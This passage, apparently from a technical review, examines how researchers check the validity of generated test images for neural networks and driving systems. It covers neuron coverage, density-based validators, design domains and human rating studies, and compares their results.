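Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025), in *AI-Augmented Metamorphic Testing for Comprehensive Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, define a metamorphic relation so that it holds only if the source and transformed inputs both lie inside the design domain. The definition relies on a function that checks an image against each of the domain's conditions. For computed fog the check is trivial, because the tester chose β. For images from Stable Diffusion, the generator they propose to use, someone would have to estimate the visibility from the picture.

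### Tests beyond the limit

Tests outside the domain are still worth running, and the 2022 draft calls for them. Testing should cover operation inside the domain, crossing its boundary, and behaviour beyond it, such as refusing to switch on. A model that outputs only a steering angle cannot pass or fail a test outside the domain, because it cannot signal that conditions are unsuitable. Such a test needs a complete system, or at least a monitor like DeepRoad's validator running alongside the model.

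Failures beyond the 150-metre visibility limit also measure the margin of safety. If the lane-keeping system first leaves its lane at a visibility of 90 metres, it has a 60-metre margin. If it does so at 145 metres, a small error in estimating the fog could put the car off the road. The system meets its stated domain in both cases, so a plain count of failures below the limit would be misleading. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, report 600 failures of lane-keeping systems under generated conditions, 20 times as many as under the simulator's own. They call these conditions new design domains, but a domain is strictly whatever the maker has declared, and a failure outside it counts as a defect only if the system should have noticed that it had left the domain and did not.

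Because makers define the design domain, they can exclude awkward failures by narrowing it. They can't do this with a limit based on human vision, because they have no say in what people can recognise. As a partial safeguard, the 2022 draft distinguishes the design domain from the target operational domain, the real conditions where the vehicle will be used, and asks developers to compare their domain with what the operators need before deployment. A shuttle that isn't allowed to run when visibility is below 150 metres could suit a park that is rarely foggy, but it would often be out of service in a valley with fog every autumn morning.

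## A check of three published test generators for invalid inputs

A tester without human judges or a declared design domain can still assess the validity of test images by how closely they resemble the model's training data. In 2021, Dola and colleagues did this for three published test generators, DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic. On average, 42% of the generated tests were invalid by this criterion, and all of DeepConcolic's were. These figures depend heavily on the measure of resemblance, and the criterion can exclude rare images that a system has to handle.

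### Three generators that chase neuron coverage

All three tools search for images that raise neuron coverage, the measure that also guided DeepTest's search for combinations. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) introduced the measure in *DeepXplore*. Ordinary code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run, is almost meaningless for a neural network. In most of the systems they tested, a single random input ran all of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. For a set of tests T and an activation threshold t, the definition is:

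NC(T) = (neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one input in T) / (all neurons)

Neuron coverage depends on the activation threshold t, which the tester chooses. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) describe a six-neuron network in which the same input yields 67% coverage at t = 0 and 17% at t = 0.75.

The tools make their images in different ways:

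- DeepXplore needs several networks trained for the same task. It changes a seed image by gradient ascent, which means calculating how each pixel affects a goal and nudging the pixels in the direction that increases it. The goal combines neuron coverage with disagreement between the networks. The user limits the changes to one type: lighting (brightening or darkening the whole image), occlusion (a small patch of random pixels) or blackout (altering small squares in random places).
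- DLFuzz needs only one network. It adds faint noise to a seed image to make a wrong answer more likely and coverage higher, while keeping the image close to the original.
- DeepConcolic combines records of actual runs with symbolic reasoning about the network, and computes inputs that activate neurons not yet covered. In this experiment it started from one image and had 12 hours.

DeepXplore compares several networks on one image, whereas a metamorphic relation compares one network's outputs on two images. Both methods need valid images. If an image shows nothing recognisable, it has no correct label, so a disagreement between networks doesn't reveal a fault in any of them.

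### How the check works

Dola and colleagues tested classifiers for two sets of images: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and SVHN, which contains colour photographs of digits in street scenes. For each set, the check had four steps:

1. Train a variational autoencoder (VAE) on the classifier's training images. Its encoder compresses an image into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers. Its decoder takes a sample from that distribution and gives, for every pixel, an expected brightness and a spread around it.
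2. Score each test image by its reconstruction probability, which is how probable the image's actual pixels are under the decoder's prediction. The VAE reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so they score low.
3. Score a second dataset that stands for invalid inputs. It must have images of the same size but unrelated content. Dola and colleagues used pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) for the handwritten digits, and small colour photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR10) for the street digits.
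4. Try a range of thresholds and keep the one with the highest F-measure, 2PR/(P + R). Here P is the share of rejected images that come from the unrelated dataset, and R is the share of the unrelated dataset that the threshold rejects.

A test image that scores below the threshold counts as invalid. The best F-measure was 0.99 for the handwritten digits and 0.94 for the street digits, where 1 is perfect. The threshold chosen for handwritten digits rejected 0.3% of the genuine digits and accepted 1.4% of the clothing images. The threshold chosen for street digits rejected 2.4% of the genuine digits and accepted 6.2% of the animal and vehicle images.

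### 42% on average, and a second opinion

Dola and colleagues gave DeepXplore and DLFuzz 500 seed images from each dataset and tested four classifiers per dataset. They then repeated the check with PixelCNN++, a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it and so calculates an image's probability directly. The table shows the share of tests that each check classified as invalid.

| Generator | Images | VAE | PixelCNN++ |
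|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, occlusion | handwritten digits | over 90% | high |
| DeepXplore, lighting | handwritten digits | 94%, 63% and twice under 1% | high |
| DeepXplore, blackout | handwritten digits | under 1% | none |
| DLFuzz | handwritten digits | 36–46% for three classifiers, under 1% for the fourth | 100% |
| DLFuzz | street digits | 9–20% | over 60% |
| DeepConcolic | both | 100% | 100% |

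The average of 42% is a poor guide to any particular tool because the individual figures range from almost 0% to 100%. On the same dataset, 94% of the inputs DeepXplore made by changing the lighting were invalid for one classifier and under 1% for another. This may be because the search keeps changing an image for longer when the networks are hard to fool.

The two checks agree on DeepConcolic, and the evidence that it generates invalid inputs is strong, but they disagree on DLFuzz. For one classifier, the VAE classified over 99% of DLFuzz's tests as valid, while PixelCNN++ classified all of them as invalid. Both models separated handwritten digits from clothing with an F-measure of 0.99, so their scores on that task don't show which is right about a digit with faint noise.

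The noise may explain the difference. Each handwritten digit image has 784 pixels, and PixelCNN++ multiplies their probabilities. If noise makes each pixel 1% less probable, the probability of the whole image falls by a factor of about 2,600, even though a person would hardly see a change.

### Coverage from invalid tests

Invalid tests also made some test sets look more thorough. For LeNet-1, a digit classifier with 52 neurons, 100 valid DeepXplore tests activated 36 neurons, a coverage of 0.692. Adding 100 invalid tests raised this to 42 neurons, or 0.808. In ordinary software, such a rise would be useful because invalid inputs exercise the error-checking code. A neural network usually has no separate part for checking errors, so the six extra neurons are not evidence that the tests cover the classifier's real work better. For DLFuzz on the same network, the invalid tests activated no neurons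 that the valid ones had missed.

In 72% of the comparisons across classifiers, tools and four kinds of coverage, invalid tests covered at least as much as valid ones. This figure overstates the problem because DeepConcolic produced no valid tests, so a third of the comparisons counted toward the 72% automatically. Among the rest, the share was just under 60%, including a few ties in which both valid and invalid tests had zero coverage.

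### Searching only among probable images

Dola and colleagues proposed building the density check into the search. Their version of DeepXplore adds a term to the goal:

new goal = DeepXplore's goal + λ · reconstruction probability

The weight λ sets how strongly the search favours images that resemble the training data. At each step, the tool changes the image slightly and checks whether the networks disagree and the score is above the threshold. It keeps the first image that meets both conditions, and stops searching from a seed after 30 steps if none does.

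From 200 seeds for each of the four handwritten-digit classifiers, the new version produced 191 valid tests in total, compared with 36 from plain DeepXplore. The paper gives the ratio as 5.6, slightly higher than the ratio of these rounded counts. For the street digits, the new version produced 141 valid tests, compared with 85. The average time to find a valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. Plain DeepXplore spent much of its time generating images that the check rejected.

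The result is partly circular, because the same VAE steered the search and decided which tests were valid. Every test that the new version keeps must therefore pass the check. The search may also find images that the VAE wrongly scores as valid, just as DeepXplore finds images that classifiers get wrong. Dola and colleagues did not show the new tests to people or score them with PixelCNN++, which had already disagreed with the VAE about other tests. They acknowledge that they tried the remedy with only one density model and one generator.

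### The first snow

A lane-keeping system may be trained only on drives from April to October, even though its design domain includes light snow. A photograph of a road with thin snow on the verges and visible lane markings is then out-of-distribution, so a density check will probably reject it, even though the photograph is real, a driver can follow the road in it, and the system is supposed to handle it. If a tester renders such a scene and the car steers off the road, the check discards the failure before anyone sees it. DeepRoad's validator rejected most real photographs of snow in this way.

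The check can also accept an unfair test. For example, if an image generator reverses a bend in the road, the resulting image may still look like thousands of training images.

Dola and colleagues equate validity with density for the same reason that DeepRoad has a validator, which is that nobody can guarantee a model's accuracy on images unlike its training data. They also suggest putting the check into the finished product, so that the system returns an error for unfamiliar inputs. The classifier would then never receive the snowy photograph, so it would be fair to test it only on images that the check accepts.

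This argument works if testers also examine the check itself, as Dola and colleagues say they should. Otherwise the filter leaves a serious defect unreported. For example, a car that returns an error on every snowy morning doesn't leave the road, but it fails to do what its makers promised. If the product has no such check, the snowy image reaches the model, and filtering the tests hides how the model responds.

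Instead of deleting low-scoring failures, a tester can review each one to check whether a person can recognise the road and whether the condition lies inside the design domain. The snowy road passes both checks, whereas an unrecognisable DeepConcolic image fails the first.

### The unrelated dataset moves the threshold

Riccio and Tonella call the choice of the unrelated dataset critical, because it affects the threshold and therefore which inputs are judged valid. For example, if genuine digits score between 80 and 100 and pictures of clothing score between 10 and 30, every threshold from 30 to 80 separates the two sets perfectly. A smudged digit that scores 60 is valid at a threshold of 50 and invalid at 70, but the F-measure is the same at both thresholds. Handwritten letters also have unrelated categories and could have the same image size. If letters that score between 50 and 90 replace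 the clothing, the best threshold rises to about 80 and the smudged digit becomes invalid, although neither the digit nor the classifier has changed.

Choosing the unrelated set is even harder for road images. A set of indoor photographs may make the threshold so lenient that almost any outdoor scene passes, but by using a set of snowy roads, the tester decides in advance that snow is invalid.

The scores can also be too high for invalid inputs. Dola and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model trained on CIFAR10 can give higher probabilities to images of street digits than to CIFAR10 images. They chose their two datasets partly because they do not have this problem. A team building such a check for road photographs would first have to find out whether the problem occurs there.

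*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Stocco, Weiss, Calzana and Tonella, proposes a detector called SelfOracle that needs no unrelated dataset, which removes one arbitrary choice. According to Riccio and Tonella, it fits a statistical curve to a VAE's reconstruction errors on the training images and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of normal images, such as 1%, exceeds it. The snowy road's error would still exceed the threshold, because the curve describes only the weather in the training data. In Riccio and Tonella's study, automated checks agreed with people 78% of the time.

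### More coverage, less natural images

Harel-Canada and colleagues examined whether neuron coverage is worth pursuing at all. They took two standard methods for creating adversarial images, which are images with tiny changes designed to cause a wrong answer, and added a term that spreads activity more evenly across neurons and so raises coverage. With these they built 2,095 test sets of 100 images each, using digits, CIFAR10 photographs and Udacity road images, and eight networks. They then measured whether sets with higher coverage were better in three respects, with 64 correlations for each:

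| Hoped-for benefit | Strong positive correlations |
|---|---|
| More wrong answers found | 2 of 64 |
| More natural images | 1 of 64 |
| A balanced range of predictions | 3 of 64 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues measured naturalness partly with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the distributions of generated and original images in the feature space of a neural network. They write that higher coverage always increased this distance, but in their table it rose with coverage in 24 of 32 cases and fell in 8. Sets of 100 images are also small for a metric that is sensitive to sample size, so individual correlations may be unreliable. Still, the overall pattern does not support the idea that higher coverage leads to realistic tests.

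One experiment on digits raised neuron coverage by about 40%. Afterwards, the network classified 45% of the images as 8s, although the set contained equal numbers of all ten digits. Images of an 8 tend to activate more neurons than images of other digits, so the easiest way to raise coverage was to change images so that the network classified them as 8s.

They also ran the published code of DeepXplore and DeepTest and found that both turned many driving scenes completely white while keeping the original steering angles. Nobody can steer by a white image, so any failure reported on one is false. They give no count, so it is unknown how many of the failures DeepTest reported in 2017 came from white images.

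*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) had already argued that the faults credited to high coverage more likely came from the search for adversarial images. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) adds that researchers had validated coverage measures mostly on adversarial images, which does not show that the measures help find faults with natural images. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 papers for *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* and still list the link between coverage and the aims of testing as an unsolved problem.

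### Generating rare images on purpose

Three of the four researchers who developed CIT4DNN, a later tool, had worked on the 2021 study, but CIT4DNN seeks out improbable images. The CIT4DNN paper, *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024), cites the fatal crash of a Tesla whose Autopilot did not detect the white side of a lorry's trailer against a bright sky. Such a scene is rare, but a driving system must cope with it.

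CIT4DNN generates images with a VAE, whose encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, a point in the latent space. Training makes these numbers follow a bell curve, so a point's distance from the centre indicates how often such an image should occur. In a space with many dimensions, random points rarely fall very far from the centre or very close to it. CIT4DNN chooses points at these rare distances. It divides each dimension into 20 intervals and places the points so that every combination of intervals in any three dimensions occurs at least once. The decoder then turns the points into images.

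The table shows the share of tests on which two networks disagreed, calculated from the published counts. The common region contains 99% of random points, while the rarest region in the experiments contains about one in 10,000.

| Images | Common region | Rarest region |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| Clothing | 24.4% | 27.0% |
| Street digits | 18.6% | 24.6% |
| Runways seen from an aircraft | 12.9% | 17.0% |
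| Simulated roads | 6.0% | 6.0% |

For handwritten digits, disagreements were almost four times as frequent among rare images. A tester who discarded those images as improbable would lose most of the reported failures. For the simulated roads, the case closest to driving, rarity made no difference. This may be because the VAE reproduced roads poorly. Only 27% of the real road images had a generated image close to them, compared with 75% for handwritten digits.

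Dola, McDaniel and colleagues measured realism only for images from the common region, so it is unclear how many of the rare images a person would recognise. They expect points too far out to give images that no longer resemble the training data, and leave finding where this begins to future work. CIT4DNN also draws only on features that the VAE has learned. It can combine a bright sky with a pale lorry if both occur in the training data, but a VAE trained on summer roads can't be relied on to produce snow.

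More recent tools target faults more directly. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) criticizes CIT4DNN for looking for rare inputs without targeting a model's weaknesses. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) searches for images between two classes, where the model is about equally confident in both. A person may also find such an image ambiguous, for example a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, in which case neither answer is clearly wrong. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) therefore treats a changed prediction as something for the tester to investigate, not as a definite error.

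## Human studies of generated test images

A density check is an easier alternative to asking people what an image shows. Riccio and Tonella had 220 paid online workers assess 1,080 generated images, each of which had made a classifier give an unexpected answer. Judging by the workers' answers, only about half of these reported failures were genuine. Most of the other images showed something recognisable, but no longer what the test expected. In human studies of altered driving scenes, people answer broader questions, and their answers are harder to turn into a count of genuine failures.

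### Five generators and one starting class

Two of the five tools, DeepXplore and DLFuzz, change the pixels of existing images. Riccio and Tonella adapted DeepXplore to look for errors in a single classifier instead of disagreements between several. The other three tools work on a more compact description of the image:

- Sinvad uses a generative model that turns a short list of numbers, a latent vector, into an image. It adds a random amount to one number at a time and looks for changes that bring the classifier closer to a wrong answer.
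- Feature Perturbations also uses a generative model, but it alters the output of the model's first layers, which control high-level features of the image. It keeps the altered values within the range that occurred in training, whereas Sinvad sets no such limit.
- DeepJanus, which Riccio and Tonella had developed earlier, converts a digit into a line drawing defined by control points. It moves the points and turns the drawing back into pixels.

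Each tool made 100 handwritten digits in the style of MNIST and 100 house numbers in the style of SVHN. Every tool except DeepJanus also made 20 photographs in the style of ImageNet. Riccio and Tonella found no good way to describe complex scenes as line drawings, so DeepJanus made no photographs. To save computing time, every digit and house number started as a 5 and every photograph as a pizza. The results therefore show how easily a 5 turns into something else, and other digits may behave differently.

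### What the workers answered

Riccio and Tonella recruited workers with an approval rate above 95% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers identified what each image showed instead of rating it. For digits, they chose from the ten digits and "not a handwritten digit" (or "not a house number"). For photographs, they chose from the expected class, the class the classifier had given, another real-world object, or no real-world object. The digit questions gave no hint of the expected answer, but the photograph questions listed "pizza" as an option, which may have helped people see a pizza in an unclear picture.

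Each survey mixed images from all the tools and included one attention check, an image with an obvious answer. Riccio and Tonella discarded the answers of anyone who got it wrong. Two workers completed each survey. An image counted as valid if both assigned it a class and invalid if both said it belonged to none. If they disagreed, Riccio and Tonella dropped the image.

The last column of the table gives the number of images that both workers recognised and that still showed the original class. These numbers are derived from the published figures, assuming that the label shares refer to all the images that both workers called valid.

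| Generator | Images | Workers agreed on validity | Valid, of those | Label kept, of the valid | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | handwritten digits | 93% | 81% | 92% | 69 of 100 |
| DLFuzz | handwritten digits | 99% | 100% | 99% | 98 of 100 |
| Sinvad | handwritten digits | 96% | 100% | 58% | 56 of 100 |
| Feature Perturbations | handwritten digits | 94% | 99% | 54% | 50 of 100 |
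| DeepJanus | handwritten digits | 96% | 100% | 93% | 89 of 100 |
| DeepXplore | house numbers | 68% | 77% | 79% | 41 of 100 |
| DLFuzz | house numbers | 73% | 96% | 50% | 35 of 100 |
| Sinvad | house numbers | 74% | 90% | 9% | 6 of 100 |
| Feature Perturbations | house numbers | 75% | 81% | 46% | 28 of 100 |
| DeepJanus | house numbers | 76% | 61% | 9% | 4 of 100 |
| DeepXplore | photographs | 100% | 90% | 94% | 17 of 20 |
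| DLFuzz | photographs | 100% | 100% | 95% | 19 of 20 |
| Sinvad | photographs | 50% | 60% | 83% | 5 of 20 |
| Feature Perturbations | photographs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20 of 20 |

### How many reports survive

Sinvad's house numbers look good until someone checks the label. The workers agreed on 74 of the 100 images and called 67 of those valid, which is 90%. But only 9% of the valid images still showed a 5:

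0.90 × 0.09 ≈ 0.08

About 8 in 100 of the reported failures are genuine if the images on which the workers disagreed resemble the others. Without that assumption, the study confirms only 6 in 100. A tester who checked only that the images looked like house numbers would have accepted nearly all of them.

In one example from the paper, the workers saw a 1 in an image the test had labelled 5. If the classifier predicted 1, Sinvad recorded a correct answer as a failure. If it predicted 7, both the prediction and the recorded label were wrong. Riccio and Tonella do not report how often the classifier agreed with the workers, so it may also have been wrong on some of the other 61 valid images. Finding those errors would require people to relabel the images, because the old labels no longer apply.

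Across all the tools and datasets, the study confirmed 537 of the 1,080 reported failures. Another 282 images were recognisable but their labels had changed, 95 were unrecognisable, and the workers disagreed on the remaining 166. Label changes caused about three times as many false failure reports as unrecognisable images.

House numbers fared worst with every tool that made them. These images are only 32 by 32 pixels and sometimes include parts of neighbouring digits, so they are hard to read even before a tool alters them. The workers disagreed about the validity of 24% to 32% of them. Riccio and Tonella report no results for unaltered house numbers, so it is unclear how much of this disagreement the tools caused.

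Dropping the disputed images raises the share of images counted as valid. Suppose some images are so blurred that each worker has an even chance of naming a digit. On average, both workers will name a digit for a quarter of these images, both will reject a quarter, and they will disagree on half. The study drops the disputed half and counts half of the rest as valid. Riccio and Tonella define a valid image as one that a person can confidently label, so an image that divides two people is arguably invalid. If disputed images counted as invalid, Sinvad's share of valid house numbers would fall from 90% to 67%, and its share of valid photographs from 60% to 30%.

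In an earlier human study, Riccio and Tonella found that images causing errors were more likely to be invalid when the classifier was good than when it was poor. One likely reason is that a tool has to distort an image more to mislead a good classifier. As a system improves, a growing share of its reported failures may therefore be false.

### SelfOracle and the density check against people

Riccio and Tonella also ran two automated validators on the same images. One was the density check of Dola and colleagues. The other was SelfOracle, which sets its threshold by fitting a curve to the reconstruction errors on the training images. The curve is a gamma distribution, a lopsided one for quantities that are never negative. Riccio and Tonella allowed a false alarm rate of 0.01%, so the threshold θ for the error e satisfies:

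P(e > θ) = 0.0001

In theory, SelfOracle then rejects one in 10,000 images of the kind it was trained on.

The validators agreed with the workers on 78% of the images, averaged over both validators and all three datasets. SelfOracle did better than the density check on handwritten digits (83% against 67%) and house numbers (76% against 70%), and both scored 87% on photographs.

Riccio and Tonella call this a good match, but the workers accepted most images, so a rule that accepts every image agrees with them 88% of the time when averaged in the same way, which is better than either validator. Of the 95 images that both workers rejected, SelfOracle caught 29. All 29 were DeepJanus house numbers, and SelfOracle rejected 75 of the 76 images in that group, whether or not people could read them. It also rejected 107 images that the workers had recognised. The density check caught 40 of the 95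 and wrongly rejected 216.

Three groups of images account for most of the trouble:

- On DeepXplore's handwritten digits, the density check agreed with the workers 11% of the time and SelfOracle 16%. SelfOracle rejected 60 of the 75 digits that people could read, mostly because the background was no longer black. Both validators accepted all 18 images that the workers rejected. DeepXplore had turned some of its images almost completely white or black, and an almost uniform picture may be easy for the network to reconstruct.
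- DeepJanus turned house numbers into black-and-white drawings that look nothing like the colour photographs in the training data. People could read 46 of the 76, but neither validator accepted any of those 46.
- On photographs, both validators accepted everything, including pictures made of disconnected fragments in which people saw no real object. ImageNet is so varied that the networks had learned to reconstruct almost any texture. The density check also had no useful threshold, because it reconstructed the unrelated images, which were celebrity faces, about as well as the ImageNet ones.

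The validators measure similarity in low-level features, while the workers judged what the whole picture showed. Riccio and Tonella suggest training validators on slightly noisy images and adding information about meaning, possibly collected from people, but neither change would let the validators detect a 5 that has turned into a convincing 1.

### Asking about realism separately

The workers in that study were not asked whether a digit looked real, so they could accept a crude drawing. Weissl and colleagues asked two questions about each image: how realistic it looked on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether it contained an object of a named class (yes, no or unsure). They were comparing HyNeA with two other generators, Mimicry and GIFTbench. HyNeA attaches a small control network to an image generator and adjusts it for each image until the classifier gives a chosen wrong answer. Two groups,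 of 11 and 9 people, gave valid responses, each for a different set of ImageNet-style pictures.

| Tool | Original class still present | Realism (0 to 1) | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 79% | 0.75 | 2.5% |
| GIFTbench | 46% | 0.44 | 7.5% |
| Mimicry | 29% | 0.39 | 7.5% |

The tool that preserved the most labels also made the most realistic images, but Weissl and colleagues do not break the realism scores down by whether the label was preserved. Their question about labels was easier to answer with "yes" than the one in the earlier study. If a generator adds a hen to a picture of a cock, a person asked whether there is a cock will say yes, although either label from the classifier would be defensible. Each group saw ten images from HyNeA and ten from Mimicry but only two from GIFTbench, so GIFTbench's figures are based on four images.

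### Drivers judge edited road scenes

Studies of driving scenes need to ask people other questions, because a road has no short list of labels to choose from. *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) presented RMT, a tool that lets testers write relations in plain English. One example requires the car to slow down by at least 30% when a pedestrian is added beside the road. RMT works out which object to change, how to change it and what response to expect. It then pastes in an object cut from another photograph, or uses a generative network to redraw part of the scene or change the weather.

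RMT made 3,846 new images from 942 road images and seven rules. It reported 2,184, 1,314 and 941 abnormal predictions for three models that predict steering angle or speed. Deng and colleagues noted that earlier researchers had counted such predictions without checking whether the predictions broke any traffic rule. They therefore asked 64 drivers on Mechanical Turk to assess the generated images and the reported failures. They call this the first large human study of its kind, and conclude that the images were authentic and that the drivers considered most of the abnormal predictions meaningful.

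A majority of meaningful reports is a weak guarantee, because if 60% of the 4,439 abnormal predictions were meaningful, almost 1,800 would still be false. A relation such as "slow down by at least 30%" can also produce false reports. Even when the image is flawless, a driver might reasonably slow down by only 20% for a pedestrian who is standing still, so people have to judge the rule as well as the image.

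*AutoMT* extends this approach by using language models to extract the relations from traffic rules in Germany and California. Three experts in metamorphic testing agreed or strongly agreed that the relation matched the rule in 93% of their ratings for Germany and 94% for California. In some of the exceptions, a sensible rule could produce a false report. One relation required a car to slow down when a 50 km/h sign appeared, which is wrong if the car is already below that speed. Another required a car to keep its speed at a green light, which is wrong if it is waiting at the light. The framework tries to avoid such cases by choosing recordings to which the relation applies.

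To make a test, the framework edits one frame of a recording, for example by adding a red light. A video generator then produces a short clip from the edited frame and the car's motion. Software discards the clip if the road type has changed, if the relation is inconsistent, or if the edit isn't visible. Only 41% of the German clips and 48% of the Californian clips passed, mostly because the editing tools failed to make the requested change. The human study used 118 pairs of source and edited clips, drawn at random from those that passed, so its ratings don't cover the discarded clips.

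### What 15 drivers thought of the clips

The 15 participants, all licensed drivers, were first asked how realistic the edited clip looked, with visual quality and consistency with the original given as examples. On a scale from 1 to 5, the mean rating was 3.61 and the median 4, and 64.5% of the cases scored above neutral.

Agreement between the drivers was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.27. Kappa measures how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

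κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If raters would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.27 means they agreed about 64% of the time. *AutoMT* uses a weighted version, which gives partial credit for ratings that are close together.

The question probably contributed to the disagreement because it asks about both image quality and consistency with the original, and a clip can be good on one and poor on the other. Anyone who gave a rating below neutral had to explain it, and the explanations are more useful than the average rating. One person objected to missing trees, which the editing tool had removed to make room for the new pedestrians. Their absence doesn't affect how the car should drive. Another person found a clip with an added yellow light blurry and unnaturally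 smooth, which the paper attributes to the video generator. That blur might affect how the model drives. Another complaint, that pedestrians rarely appear in such a place, concerned neither image quality nor consistency.

The second question was whether the driving model's predicted motion was reasonable, given the change to the scene. The table compares the drivers' answers with the outcome of the metamorphic relation, as shares of all cases.

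| | Drivers saw a violation | Drivers saw no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Relation violated | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| Relation satisfied | 19.0% | 36.9% |

The drivers and the relation agreed in 66.2% of cases. Chance alone would produce about 50% agreement, given how often each found a violation. The drivers rejected 34% of the violations that the relation reported, or 14.8 / (29.3 + 14.8). The paper gives the false positive rate as 14.8%, which is a share of all cases. The drivers also saw a violation in 34% of the cases that the relation had passed.

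Both kinds of disagreement can come from the relation rather than the image. In one case, the framework added snow and the model kept its speed. The relation required it to slow down, but the drivers considered the conditions safe enough. In another, the framework added a red light and the model slowed down, which satisfied the relation, but the drivers expected the car to stop. The drivers' judgments are also an uncertain standard, since their agreement on this question was low (kappa = 0.25).

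### Real photographs among the edited ones

Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026) included real images in the rating study for *CoLT-Drive*. They used an image-editing model to insert 50 kinds of rare objects into 29 road scenes, producing 3,536 images for testing vision-language models, which take both pictures and text. The tested model must choose a pair of actions, such as slowing down and moving slightly to the left. Some objects look alike but call for different actions, such as a pothole, which a car should slow down and steer around, and a dark stain, which it can drive straight over.

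The correct answer changes with each inserted object, so Tang and colleagues had three reviewers independently list the acceptable actions for each of the 1,768 images with normal traffic. The reviewers produced identical lists for 78.5% of the images and settled the rest by discussion. For the other 1,768 images, which are copies with the surrounding vehicles removed, the team started from these lists and added any actions that the empty road made safe. This avoids false reports from changed labels but takes a lot of human work.

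For the rating study, five people scored 250 of the edited images and 75 real photographs of unusual road situations, without knowing which were which. They used scales from 1 to 5:

| Images | Visual realism | Physical plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Edited | 4.31 | 4.47 |
| Real | 4.58 | 4.63 |

The gap in realism is small, but the confidence intervals don't overlap. Tang and colleagues do not claim that the edited images look as good as real ones. The raters agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 for realism and 0.82 for plausibility. Like kappa, alpha is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

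The edited images had advantages that most test images lack. Tang and colleagues chose scenes with a clear view and no bad weather, glare or dense traffic, regenerated poor results from scratch, and put the images through six rounds of human review. The real photographs came from a different collection and showed different places, so the 0.27-point gap may also reflect differences between the two sources. A stricter test would compare a photograph of a real traffic cone on a road with a photograph of the empty road edited to add the same cone.

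### Comparing the studies

| Study | Raters | What they judged | Real images rated | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riccio and Tonella | 2 per image | what the image shows | no baseline | 50–100%, by tool and dataset |
| Weissl and colleagues | 11 and 9, in two groups | realism; presence of a named class | no baseline | κ = 0.34 |
| *AutoMT* | 15 drivers in total | realism; whether the motion was reasonable | no, but drivers saw the source clip | κ = 0.27 and 0.25 |
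| Tang and colleagues | 5 | realism; plausibility | 75, rated blind | α = 0.78 and 0.82 |

A rating of edited images means little without a rating of real ones for comparison. The edited clips' score of 3.61 would be excellent if the drivers had rated the original clips 3.8 on average, but poor if they had rated them 4.7. Real images do not always receive top marks, and in Tremblay and colleagues' study of rendered rain, viewers gave real photographs of rain only 0.77 out of 1.

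The agreement figures are not directly comparable either, because the percentages for the digits and photographs are not corrected for chance. Two workers who each accepted 98% of the images at random would agree on 96% of them, which is about the level the study found for handwritten digits. The agreement on digits is therefore weak evidence that the workers looked carefully, and the attention checks are better evidence.

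The question a study asks its participants determines which false reports it can find. People asked only whether an image looks realistic can miss a change in its correct label. Asking them what the image shows will reveal that change, but they may accept a crude drawing. Neither question establishes whether the image falls within the system's design domain.

The choice of images affects the results of these studies. Riccio and Tonella showed people only images that had caused an unexpected answer, which is the right group for estimating how many reports are genuine. The realism ratings in *AutoMT* cover clips that the driving models passed as well as those they failed. If blurred clips caused more violations than sharp ones, the average rating of 3.61 overstates the realism of the clips behind the reported failures.

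### What a person's approval cannot show

DLFuzz did best on the digits. Workers recognised 99 of its 100 images, and 98 were still a 5. Yet the classifier got all of them wrong because of faint noise that hardly affects a human reader. The workers' judgements show that the classifier made errors, but not that these errors would occur in use, since the tool had shaped the noise to cause them. Riccio and Tonella consider such images more relevant to security than to ordinary testing, because similar corruption rarely appears in practice unless the camera malfunctions. The same doubt applies to HyNeA's realistic pictures, because the tool uses the classifier's responses to decide how to change them.

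Tools that are not designed to cause errors can also leave traces that people overlook or forgive. In *AutoMT*, the source is a real recording and a video generator produces the edited clip, so the two differ in every frame, not only in the added object. The paper acknowledges that artefacts from the generator may affect the reported violations. A neural network may react to a slightly smoother road surface that drivers looking for a pedestrian may not care about.

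Such artefacts can hide failures as well as cause them. Suppose a model predicts 12 metres per second on the real clip and 9.5 on the generated clip with a pedestrian. The test passes because the relation requires a lower speed. But if the same generator had reproduced the clip without a pedestrian, the model might have predicted 9. In that case, generating the video lowered the predicted speed, and the pedestrian didn't lower it further. A tester can check for this by running the source clip through the generator without an edit and using the model's prediction on that clip as the baseline. Human ratings can't replace this check, because both generated clips might look acceptable.

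Tang and colleagues instead compared how models behave on real and edited images, testing 13 models on the 75 real photographs and on 75 edited images with the same mix of object types. The model rankings on the two sets had a correlation of 0.93, and 70 of the 78 possible pairs of models were in the same order in both. Four versions of one small model also had similar scores on real and edited images. They chose acceptable actions on 61%, 52%, 49% and 31% of the real images, and on 61%, 53%, 50% and 32% of the full edited set.

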